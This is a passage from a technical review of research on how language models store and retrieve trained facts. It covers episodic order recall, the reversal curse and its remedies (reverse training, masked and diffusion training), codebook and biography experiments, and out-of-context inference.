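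Huet and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini for 30 passes on 3,199 questions and answers, each about a single event. Unlike Pink and colleagues, they never trained the model on the book itself. The training set included every single-event question in the test but none of the questions that matched several events or no event. The table compares the results with those of the same model when the whole book was in the prompt.

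| Events matching the question | F1 after fine-tuning on questions and answers | F1 with the book in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Two | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Three to five | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Six or more | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The 0.83 score measures recall of trained answers, so it shouldn't count as evidence of episodic recall. It does show that the weights stored many of the individual facts. In principle, the model could have combined these facts to answer the other questions, since it had learned each of Jackson Ramos's locations separately. It could often give the facts in response to questions it was trained on, but it often failed to gather them to answer a broader question. The drop to 0.37 is therefore better evidence for the "stored and out of reach" explanation than anything in the order task.

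Some of the decline probably occurs because the model tends to give short answers. Each training answer concerned a single event, so most contained one item. A model that always gave exactly one correct item would score 0.67 when two were needed and 0.18 when ten were. The second figure is close to the observed score for large sets, but the observed score for pairs was only 0.37, so short answers can't be the whole explanation.

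The fine-tuned model failed all 150 questions that had no matching event, but this may reflect how Huet and colleagues trained and prompted it more than what weights can store. The model had trained only on questions that had an answer, so it had no practice in saying that nothing matched. Its prompt also did not tell it that it could say it was unsure, while the prompts for the other conditions did.

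Huet and colleagues also asked for lists in date order, such as all the places a character had been. The fine-tuned model never gave a complete list, so the researchers had no ordering to score. With the book in the prompt, GPT-4o gave complete lists for 10 per cent of these questions. The best system, Claude 3 Haiku with retrieval, did so for 18 per cent. Each chapter states its date in the story, and the chapters are not in date order, so a model could answer every question correctly without remembering where any chapter came in the book.

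Other tests that mention chronology can also be easier than they sound. *M+* (2025), which describes a model with added long-term memory, introduces a test built from 2,638 events in five books. The model receives the book and five past events, and picks the true event from six options. The other five options are invented, so the model may succeed by recognising which event comes from the book, without knowing the order of events. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) tests a retrieval-based memory system on Huet and colleagues' benchmark, including a version with 2,000 chapters.

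### How order survives in the prompt

Much of the later research on order keeps the material in the model's input. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), for example, includes tests where models repeat a list of digits forwards or backwards. This work doesn't retest the fine-tuning result, but it helps explain why the same model can succeed when given an excerpt and fail without one.

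Part of the explanation lies in induction heads. These are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from different places in the input, that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) studied these heads in GPT-2 models they had trained. They gave the models 500 common tokens in random order, repeated the sequence, and measured where each head attended during the repetition. In models trained on Wikipedia text, attention in the relevant heads faded within a few tokens after the matching position. The models tended to reproduce sequences from the prompt in their original order, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers disabled the induction heads.

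*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* examines order memory for passages thousands of words apart. This is harder than recovering a token's neighbours, which induction heads can do, because such passages have no neighbours in common. Pink and several of the same colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then asked about the order of 50-word passages. Like human readers, both models did poorly on nearby passages and better on distant ones, where they reached at least 70 per cent accuracy.

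To test whether the models were using the plot to work out the order, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences and asked about the order in the shuffled version. Accuracy barely changed, so the models must have been using something other than the story. The result also addresses the concern that Llama 3.1 had already trained on the novel, because it is very unlikely to have trained on the shuffled copies.

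The researchers then looked for a signal of position inside the models. As a model reads, each attention head caches a list of numbers, called a value vector, for every token. For each head, they used a sequence of 60,000 random nouns to find a direction in these numbers along which passages might line up by position, then tested the same direction on the shuffled novels and a transcript of the British House of Commons. In each model, one head stood out because it had cached a signal that changed with position in the text. When a passage reappeared in the question, this head attended to the original passage and retrieved its position signal.

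To test whether the models used this signal, the researchers removed it from that one head's output while the model processed the two passages in the question. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance on average. In the 8-billion-parameter model, strengthening the signal by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9 per cent. Smaller experiments also found a single prominent head in Mistral 7B and in Qwen2.5 7B. Removing that head's contribution lowered accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent in Mistral and from 65 to 60 per cent in Qwen.

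The mechanism isn't very precise. In a preliminary test on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to put four passages in order. Its Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for random answers, was 0.63 for a 500-word excerpt and 0.31 for a 25,000-word one. Disabling the head reduced these scores to 0.54 and 0.11, so the model seems to have other ways of ordering passages in a short text but to depend heavily on this head in a long one. The comparison with human memory is also limited. Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, note that standard transformers can attend to the complete input in parallel, which human memory cannot do.

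Models also seem to learn to produce the position signal. Llama models receive token positions through rotary position encoding, but the signal remained when the researchers switched that encoding off. An untrained Llama model with random weights showed little of it. Training therefore appears to give the weights a general procedure for marking positions and reading them back, which works even on a list of random nouns.

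The position marks are in the cache, which exists only while the text is in the input. Fine-tuning a model on a novel computes similar activations for each chunk, uses them to work out the weight update, and then discards them. If someone later asks about two passages, the attention head has no cached copy of either one to attend to. This would explain why, after fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could still judge order from an excerpt but not from memory. It would still have the procedure for judging order, but no cached positions from the book to use it on.

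## Experiments on reversed questions

Pink and colleagues tested order recall with a kind of question that their fine-tuned models had not been trained to answer, so the models might have failed because the question was a poor cue. Researchers have studied reversed questions much more thoroughly. They have trained models to answer such questions, included the answer among several options, changed the training text and method, and compared the networks' internal activations for a fact and its reverse.

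### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts. One invented person was Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. Every training sentence put the name first for 30 people and the description first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used.

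The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these sentences, then tested them with prompts that were not in the training data. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Exact answers, same order | Exact answers, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent score is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name.

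A model could score zero even if training had moved it slightly towards the right answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the models a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They trained each of the four model sizes three times and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. The test wasn't very sensitive, since even differences of almost 1 in log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, were not significant. But the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one in eleven of the runs, so there was no sign of a rise that the test had missed.

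Changing the training settings didn't help, nor did enlarging the data set to 40,000 examples. Llama 7B also failed when the researchers updated all its weights, so the limits of LoRA can't be the cause.

The effect extends beyond names. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. Some instructions gave the question first ("Answer this question with that answer") and others the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). When tested on the questions themselves, the models scored above 80 per cent after question-first training and below 7 per cent after answer-first training.

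### Real celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 gave the right name in at least one of ten attempts for 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

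GPT-4's scores of 79 per cent on the forward questions and 33 per cent on the reversed ones are often quoted together, but they have different denominators. The reversed questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied. Its forward score on those pairs was therefore 100 per cent by construction, which makes the gap 67 percentage points rather than 46.

The cause is less certain here than in the experiments with invented data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent's name first. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked this possibility with Llama models that had no such training, and these were also much better at naming parents than children.

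### Practice with reversed questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on biographies they had written of 100,000 invented people, so they controlled all of the models' training. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers then taught the models to answer reversed questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

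These models had thousands of examples of what the question required, a control that Pink and colleagues' order experiment lacked. Accuracy on the other half was still close to zero, even on the easiest version, which gave all six facts and asked only for the person's first name. Much larger models trained on 50 times as many biographies did no better.

One version of the data had five biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. The model therefore often had to predict a name, such as "Anya Briar Forger", just after reading that person's birth date or another fact about them. Accuracy on reversed questions still stayed near zero, probably because the model could copy the name from an earlier sentence.

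Accuracy improved when Allen-Zhu and Li put the name after some or all of the facts in the training text. They conclude that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their experiments support this for next-token training on text that always gives the name first, but later work on other training methods shows that it does not hold for all transformers.

### Supplying the name

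The failure largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context. Multiple-choice questions help less because they supply the candidate names without the fact that connects one of them to the description.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models on text about the people Berglund and colleagues had invented. They asked each question in two forms, one with a free answer and one with four options, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They scored free answers by how many of the correct words they contained. The table gives the range across the six models.

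| Order in training | Model must supply | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

Models trained on texts that put the name before the description almost never produced the right name when given the description, but they could usually pick it from a list of options. Each name in the list can cue the description that followed it in training, so the model can use the name-to-description link it has learned. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the fact was available, but the description alone was too poor a cue to make it accessible.

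After description-first training, models named the right person in most of their free answers but did little better than guessing when the same name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues propose that models tend to start from the names in a question, even when the link they have learned starts from the description. To test this, they told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Every fine-tuned model started the fact with a name in at least 70 per cent of cases. In one example, a model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, and chose Pendleton.

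Lin and colleagues could not remove this tendency through training. Accuracy stayed near chance even when they trained for twenty passes through the data instead of three. Adding practice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people.

The description-first models had clearly stored who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but they could not retrieve this fact when asked a question that most people would find easier. A model's failure on one question format is therefore weak evidence that its weights lack the fact.

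### Written reasoning and newer models

Lin and colleagues' models were still more accurate after name-first training than after description-first training, even when they wrote out a relevant fact before answering. Written reasoning works better when the model can reach the answer through a series of forward steps. Allen-Zhu and Li describe how GPT-4 finds the Bible verse that precedes a given one. It writes the number of the given verse, such as 9:5, subtracts one, and recites verse 9:4. They attribute this to the many copies of the Bible online, in which verse numbers appear both before and after the text, and so suggest adding line numbers to important documents.

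GPT-4's results come from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on Wikipedia facts, but their totals combine direct and reversed questions and so don't isolate the reversal curse.

Well-known facts usually appear in both orders somewhere in a large model's training data, so the model can answer a reversed question about them correctly without reversing anything. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. In these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters still produces the reversal curse.

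### Reversing the training text

Since next-token training teaches only the direction in the text, one remedy is to train on the text in reverse as well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, do this without rewriting the sentences by hand. Applied to the Castane report, their method has four steps:

1. A program finds the names in "Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge on 4 May".
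2. It reverses the order of the words but keeps each name intact, which gives "May 4 on Orrin Bridge the closed Mirela Castane".
3. The developer mixes the reversed sentences with the originals, doubling the amount of training text.
4. The model trains on both by ordinary next-token prediction. At test time it gets an ordinary question in normal English.

In the reversed sentence, the bridge comes before Castane's name, so the model has to predict the name without being able to copy it from earlier in the sentence. The reversed text is like a second language, and the method depends on the model transferring what it learns from that text to English.

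Reversal works more reliably when it keeps names intact. In a test with artificial names, plain word-by-word reversal gave 96 per cent accuracy on reversed questions when the names were two words long, but only 2 per cent when they were five words long. Keeping the names intact gave 100 per cent accuracy at both lengths. A simpler variant, which cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses their order, also gave 100 per cent accuracy if the chunks could be at least as long as the names.

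In tests on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, training on reversed text with names kept intact raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on reversed name-first facts from 0 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on description-first facts, where the model has to produce a long description, rose only from 4 to 6 per cent. Reversing the text in random chunks of up to 25 tokens, which can hold a whole description, raised accuracy to 99 per cent on name-first facts and 70 per cent on description-first facts. The model's ability to retrieve a fact depended closely on which stretches of text were kept whole in training.

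The remedy also has limits on longer texts. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on the invented biographies and their reversals. Given all six facts about a person, the model produced the full name 99 per cent of the time, but it never did so from the birth date alone. Shared birthdays alone wouldn't reduce accuracy to zero. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other facts, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. The model also rarely gave the surname alone (0.3 per cent), although it could give the surname after first producing the rest of the name.

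The researchers also tried reversal during pre-training. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in both directions, and a comparison model on two trillion tokens in the normal direction only. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the first model named the celebrity within ten attempts on 10.4 per cent of questions, and the second on 3.9 per cent. Both scores are low, but the models were small and were not fine-tuned on these facts.

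### Training on hidden words

Another group of remedies trains the model to restore hidden words from the text on both sides. The blank-infilling models that did well in Lv and colleagues' experiment had been trained this way from the start. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama, which normally attends only to earlier tokens, by letting each token attend to later ones too during training. They adjusted the position encoding so that the distances between tokens resembled those in Llama's earlier training. They blanked out 15 per cent of the tokens at random and computed the loss on those alone. About half the training steps still used ordinary next-token prediction, to preserve the model's ability to write. After training, the model ran from left to right as usual.

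Accuracy on reversed name-first facts rose from 0 to 68 per cent for Llama 7B and to 72 per cent for Llama 13B. For description-first facts, the correct description became more probable, but the models still rarely produced it, so exact-match scores do not capture this partial gain.

To train a diffusion language model, a program chooses a proportion between 0 and 1, hides roughly that share of the tokens, and scores the model on restoring them. To write, the model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. One such model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse (cited in Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*).

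*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that seeing the text on both sides of a gap during training is not enough by itself for a model to answer reversed questions. When training hides the name in "Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge", the model learns to predict "Castane" from the bridge's name to the right of the gap. In "Who closed the Orrin Bridge?", the bridge's name is to the left of the answer, so what the model learned from the first word order has to transfer to the second.

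The paper traces this transfer in a one-layer network. If token B is at position j and the gap is at position i, B adds this amount to the score of A as the missing token:

αᵢⱼ Y_AB

Y_AB measures how strongly B supports the answer A, and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention from the gap to position j. With rotary position encoding, position affects the attention but not Y_AB. Training with the bridge on the right therefore increases Y_AB, which the model can also use when the bridge is on the left, provided that the bridge still receives enough attention. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. They don't claim that the assumptions hold in real models, but they report signs of the same mechanism in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

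In this account, the forward fact depends on a different number, Y_BA, which measures how strongly A supports B. Random masking strengthens both numbers because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. This creates two one-way links, similar to the two separate matrix entries in Zhu and colleagues' small network.

Pan and colleagues applied masking to ordinary left-to-right models without changing their attention. In their masked fine-tuning, which Coda-Forno and colleagues later used, the prompt contains a partly masked copy of the document and an instruction to recover the original. Each pass hides different words, so the model has to predict each part of the document from many combinations of the rest.

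The tests used 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025 and biographies of 100 invented people. The table shows what percentage of the words in the correct answer also appeared in the model's answer.

| Model and training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reversed | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 12 | 0 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 96 | 0 | 69 | 40 |
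| LLaDA 8B, diffusion | 89 | 70 | 91 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked | 97 | 60 | 98 | 93 |

Paraphrasing the biographies made the forward answers nearly perfect but did not improve the reversed ones. The reversal curse was milder on the Wikipedia articles, probably because natural prose often repeats a fact in more than one order. When Pan and colleagues used paraphrases that also rearranged the information in the articles, ordinary training reached 63 per cent on the reversed questions. The scores come from the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat inflated, but that can't explain a difference between 0 and 60 per cent.

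Their comparison also casts some doubt on whether reversed text is a reliable remedy. After training on reversed text with names kept intact, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 12.5 per cent on reversed questions about facts that had been stated name first, all concerning invented celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues found 90 per cent with Llama 2 7B. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

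### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues investigated whether a model that answers in both directions has stored the fact as a single memory that it can reach from either end. They used four kinds of data: artificial three-token facts, comparisons between nonsense words such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the invented celebrities, and a hierarchy of made-up categories in which "gruds" are a type of "abmes". Most facts appeared in both directions in training. The test facts appeared only as "A is B", and the model had to produce A when given B. The table gives reversed accuracy for the three data sets on which they could also test training that never hides A, the source entity.

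| Data set | Masked-word model | Left-to-right model with masked copies | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods can't be ranked from this table. On the nonsense comparisons and the celebrities, the masked-word model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

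Hiding A some of the time gave the left-to-right model some success on the artificial facts, but the masked-word model succeeded reliably only when training hid both A and B. In a further experiment, training hid A and the relation but never B. The model saw B at every training step and needed it to predict A, but it did not learn to produce B and scored zero even on the forward question.

The successful models had learned more than an association between A and B. When the researchers put B into a sentence that reversed the meaning, such as "glon are more dangerous than", the models never answered with A.

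Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared memory by recording each model's activations just before it answered. They averaged the distances between activations over 20 facts. If both directions used the same memory, the activations for "A is B" and its reverse should have been closer together than those for unrelated facts. They remained far apart under both training methods.

The activations for a fact and its reversal could be far apart and still differ in a regular way. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for its forward version, and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. For the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. For the masked-word model, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts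 about the same source. The distance measurements, however, show stronger grouping by source in the left-to-right model, so how the memories are organised remains unsettled.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they note that a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear connection. Some distance between the two sets of activations would be expected even if both answers came from the same stored fact, because one set is about to produce B and the other A. The masking results are stronger evidence than the distances because they show directly that learning one direction did not teach the models the other.

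### Reversed facts and remembered passages

The question "Who closed the Orrin Bridge?" tests semantic memory, so a correct answer after masked fine-tuning is not episodic recall, nor is a wrong answer a failure of it. The reversal curse is still relevant because a system that could recover the whole passage from part of it could find the name there, as GPT-4 does when the sentence is in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model given the description does not recover a sentence that began with the name.

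People also find it harder to recall sequences, such as the alphabet, backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a model's complete failure to reverse a learned fact.

One of the tests comes close to asking about an episode, because it concerns a position in a particular text. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for a neighbouring sentence. It gave the next one correctly 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 evidently had much of the local order in its weights, yet it could hardly ever produce the preceding sentence. This makes it easier to see how a model could have memorised stretches of a novel and still be unable to compare the positions of two scenes.

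For source memory, these results strengthen the case for putting a document's name after its text as well as before it. Another option, based on masking, is to hide the name at the start some of the time. Some fine-tuning programs compute the loss only on the answer. If the document's name is in the prompt, the model may then learn to use the name without learning to produce it, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' model used B but could not name it.

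Neither remedy would help with the time of learning, which the Castane report never mentions.

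## Experiments on other uses of trained facts

Answering a reversed question is only one way to use a fact differently from how it appeared in training. Someone who has memorised a table can usually look up any entry, even one nobody has asked about before. Lampinen and colleagues predicted that models would often fail at this too, and tested this with invented codebooks, reversals, categories and mazes. Other researchers have found models that use trained facts quite flexibly, so a good explanation has to cover both results.

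### Codebooks

A codebook in these experiments is a table that maps each of 40 input symbols to one of 128 output symbols. Lampinen and colleagues generated 4,096 codebooks and trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on documents about them. Some documents define a codebook by listing all its pairs. Others give the codebook's identifier, an input string and the encoded string. The rest contain a definition followed by an encoding.

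In some codebooks, the researchers left certain inputs out of every encoding, though the definitions still listed them. Suppose codebook 17 turns a into Q, b into M and c into T, and c is the input they left out. The training documents would look like this:

- Codebook 17, definition: a → Q, b → M, c → T
- Codebook 17, encoding: a b b a becomes Q M M Q
- Codebook 17, definition and encoding: a → Q, b → M, c → T; b a b becomes M Q M

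In the test, the model had to encode a string made up entirely of omitted inputs, such as "c c", given only the codebook's identifier.

The model could recite the definition from the identifier, including the pair c → T. It could also encode new strings of a and b from memory. It could encode c when the definition was in the prompt, but when the definition was not in the prompt, it scored close to zero on the omitted inputs.

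This is one of the clearest cases in the research of a model storing a fact but failing to use it. The weights contained the pair, since the model could recite it, and the model had learned how to apply such pairs. But the test required the encoded string straight away. If the model had written out the definition first, it would probably have succeeded, because the combined documents taught that sequence of steps.

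The same thing happened with simple reversals. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", along with the reversals of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the documents showed a fact and its reversal side by side. The model still scored near zero on the 200 missing reversals, although it could reverse a fact that was in its prompt.

### Putting the document back

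Lampinen and colleagues then trained models with oracle retrieval. In this setup the experimenter, rather than a search program, picks a relevant document and places it in the prompt, usually among several irrelevant ones. They computed no loss on the retrieved documents, so the models got no extra training in predicting them. With retrieval, the models did very well on both the codebook test and the missing reversals.

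A model trained without retrieval on much larger batches did not improve noticeably on either test, so the gains from retrieval probably didn't come just from putting more text through the model at each training step. On the reversals, retrieving only irrelevant documents didn't help either.

The benefit depended on the rest of the training data. When the researchers removed the documents that combined a definition with an encoding, or a fact with its reversal, the retrieval models scored only about 6 per cent on the codebook test and 12 per cent on the reversals. These models had relevant documents in their prompts throughout training, but apparently they also needed examples of using one part of a document to complete another before they could make much use of an episode restored to the prompt.

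Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that oracle retrieval skips the problem of finding the right document. Its success also reveals little about what the weights contain, because the answer is in the prompt.

The results for categories were less stark. The researchers described 1,100 invented entities in 11,000 short articles and asked questions with 64 possible answers. In one version, similar entities shared many properties, and even the model without retrieval did fairly well on reversals. When they chose questions and wrong answers to reduce these clues, both models did worse, and retrieval gave a clearer but still limited advantage.

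The maze experiments followed the design of the old rat studies. An agent could see only the 5 × 5 grid of squares around it and had to reach one of 20 objects. Fifteen objects served as goals during training, and the agent passed the other five many times without having to go to them. Retrieving earlier runs through the same maze made it significantly better at reaching those five, but it remained much worse at reaching them than the familiar goals. In one version, the researchers had to retrieve runs that began at or near the agent's current position, which is more help than a practical system could count on.

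### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

These models were small and were trained only on artificial data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large pre-trained model from Google, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a data set or put the data set in its prompt, then asked the same questions in both cases. The model's answer was whichever candidate answer it gave the highest probability, and the prompt did not list the candidates.

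| Data set | Training text | Test | After fine-tuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 3,600 examples | Name from description, 4 candidates | Near zero | Near perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Reversal, 2 candidates | Lower | Somewhat higher |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 examples | Conclusion from two statements, 6 candidates | Above chance | Much higher |
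| Invented categories | 2,200 short articles | Rewording, reversal and deduction | Above chance on reversals | Moderately higher overall |

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrity test, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. It always preferred wrong names that it had learned to produce during training. The score therefore reflects this learned preference as well as the lack of a usable link from the description to the right name. When Lin and colleagues put four names in the prompt, models trained on the same kind of text usually picked the right one.

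The comparison was uneven, since for the largest data sets only an eighth of the documents went into the prompt. That should have made the prompt condition do worse, so it can't explain the better results. However, on some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the larger model much less accurate with the data in its prompt. The advantage of having a text in the prompt depends on how well the model can use a long prompt.

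Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy that uses the model's skill with text in its prompt to improve the training data. A model reads each sentence and writes rewordings and reversals of it. It also reads each document alongside the rest of the data set and writes out what follows from them together. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions often worked better than putting the original data in the prompt. For reversals, this is close to training on the answers. The method's value for updating models depends on whether someone can anticipate which inferences users will need.

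Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences helped further. If a document contains both "trillips are taller than zax" and "zax are shorter than trillips", the model can predict much of the second statement from the first, so training does less to store it. The same problem arose when Castane's name appeared twice in one report, because the model could copy the second mention from the first.

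### Recited but not extracted

Models can fail to answer forward questions too, as Allen-Zhu and Li found in a companion study that used the same kind of invented biographies. They fine-tuned the models on forward questions, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", about half the people and tested them on the other half.

In the simplest version, each person had one biography, which gave six facts in a fixed order. The models learned to predict the first token of each fact with more than 99 per cent accuracy. They answered questions about the half of the people used in fine-tuning almost perfectly, but averaged only 9.7 per cent accuracy on questions about the other half. Larger models did no better, even after as many as 1,350 passes through the biographies.

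The training loss suggests why. By the time the biography reaches Forger's employer, it has already given her name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. Training raises

p(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, subject)

but the question supplies only the name. The models did best on the birth date, which came straight after the name, and even there they reached only 33 per cent. Probes of the models' activations support this explanation.

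Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and repeated the test:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

A single random order doesn't help, because each person's facts still follow one fixed sequence. Using several orders makes the preceding facts unreliable cues, so the name becomes the only cue that always works. Training on a text hundreds of times did not have this effect.

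Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. The models had evidently learned a way of storing facts that carried over from one person to another. This may partly explain why large pre-trained models, which have read many accounts of the same famous people, handle new facts better than these small models did.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into training from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even though each person had only one biography. Adding the same questions only after the models had memorised the biographies barely helped.

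*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a related condition mathematically. Fine-tuning must cover enough of the wordings through which the model learned facts of a given kind, but it need not revisit every fact. If it covers enough of them, the error on facts that fine-tuning never mentions becomes exponentially small; otherwise, the model can fail to retrieve those facts when asked the new questions, even though they remain in the weights. The proof covers only one-layer networks, but it is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording helps in much deeper ones.

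### Making rote memories usable

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, give a more optimistic account of memorisation. They trained a pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on invented facts with a meaningless marker in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes through these facts, they fine-tuned the model on some of them rewritten as ordinary questions, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then tested whether it could answer such questions about the remaining people.

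The experiment used 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. Before the second stage, the model answered 36 per cent of ordinary prompts correctly. One further pass, using 50 facts per relation and a single wording, raised this to 76 per cent on wordings the model had not seen. The method also worked in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and all eight models tested improved substantially.

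More memorisation in the first stage made the second stage more effective. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35 per cent after three first-stage passes, 89 per cent after six and 98 per cent after twenty. After twenty passes, a second stage that used only one fact with one question, repeated eight times, still gave 76 per cent accuracy.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models had also memorised their facts thoroughly, and thousands of practice questions did not help them. The form of the training text probably explains much of the difference. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name and the marker come before the answer, so the model can't learn to depend on a birth date or a university. The second stage then only has to teach it to treat a familiar question as it treats [X]. When Wu and colleagues trained on pairs of names without the marker, the second stage no longer worked.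 Their model had also learned from ordinary text what a mother is, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's had learned only from biographies.

The results were much weaker when the new question required more than a change of wording. Wu and colleagues trained the model on reversed questions for some of the facts about mothers, and its accuracy on reversals rose from 0 to 26 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when the original fact was in the prompt. On questions that combined two facts, such as where a mother's child had studied, accuracy rose from 14 to 36 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when both facts were in the prompt. That rise appeared after 20 passes of memorisation but not after 15.

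The 26 per cent score is evidence against an absolute version of the reversal curse, since guessing among 100 names would score 1 per cent. However, Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no benefit from similar practice.

### Facts that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that training can make a model's knowledge flexible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

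After training on about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time when asked directly. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. It did this without writing out any reasoning and with none of the training statements in its prompt.

Other tasks involved coins, simple functions and logical variables. In one, each model trained on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities the model assigned to the two answers showed which coin it had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The researchers calculated that telling the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence requires at least 122 flips.

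These inferences don't require the model to recover any particular document. Training sums the updates from many documents, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed. But estimating a coin's bias requires only the total, so a model could learn the bias accurately without remembering the result of any given flip.

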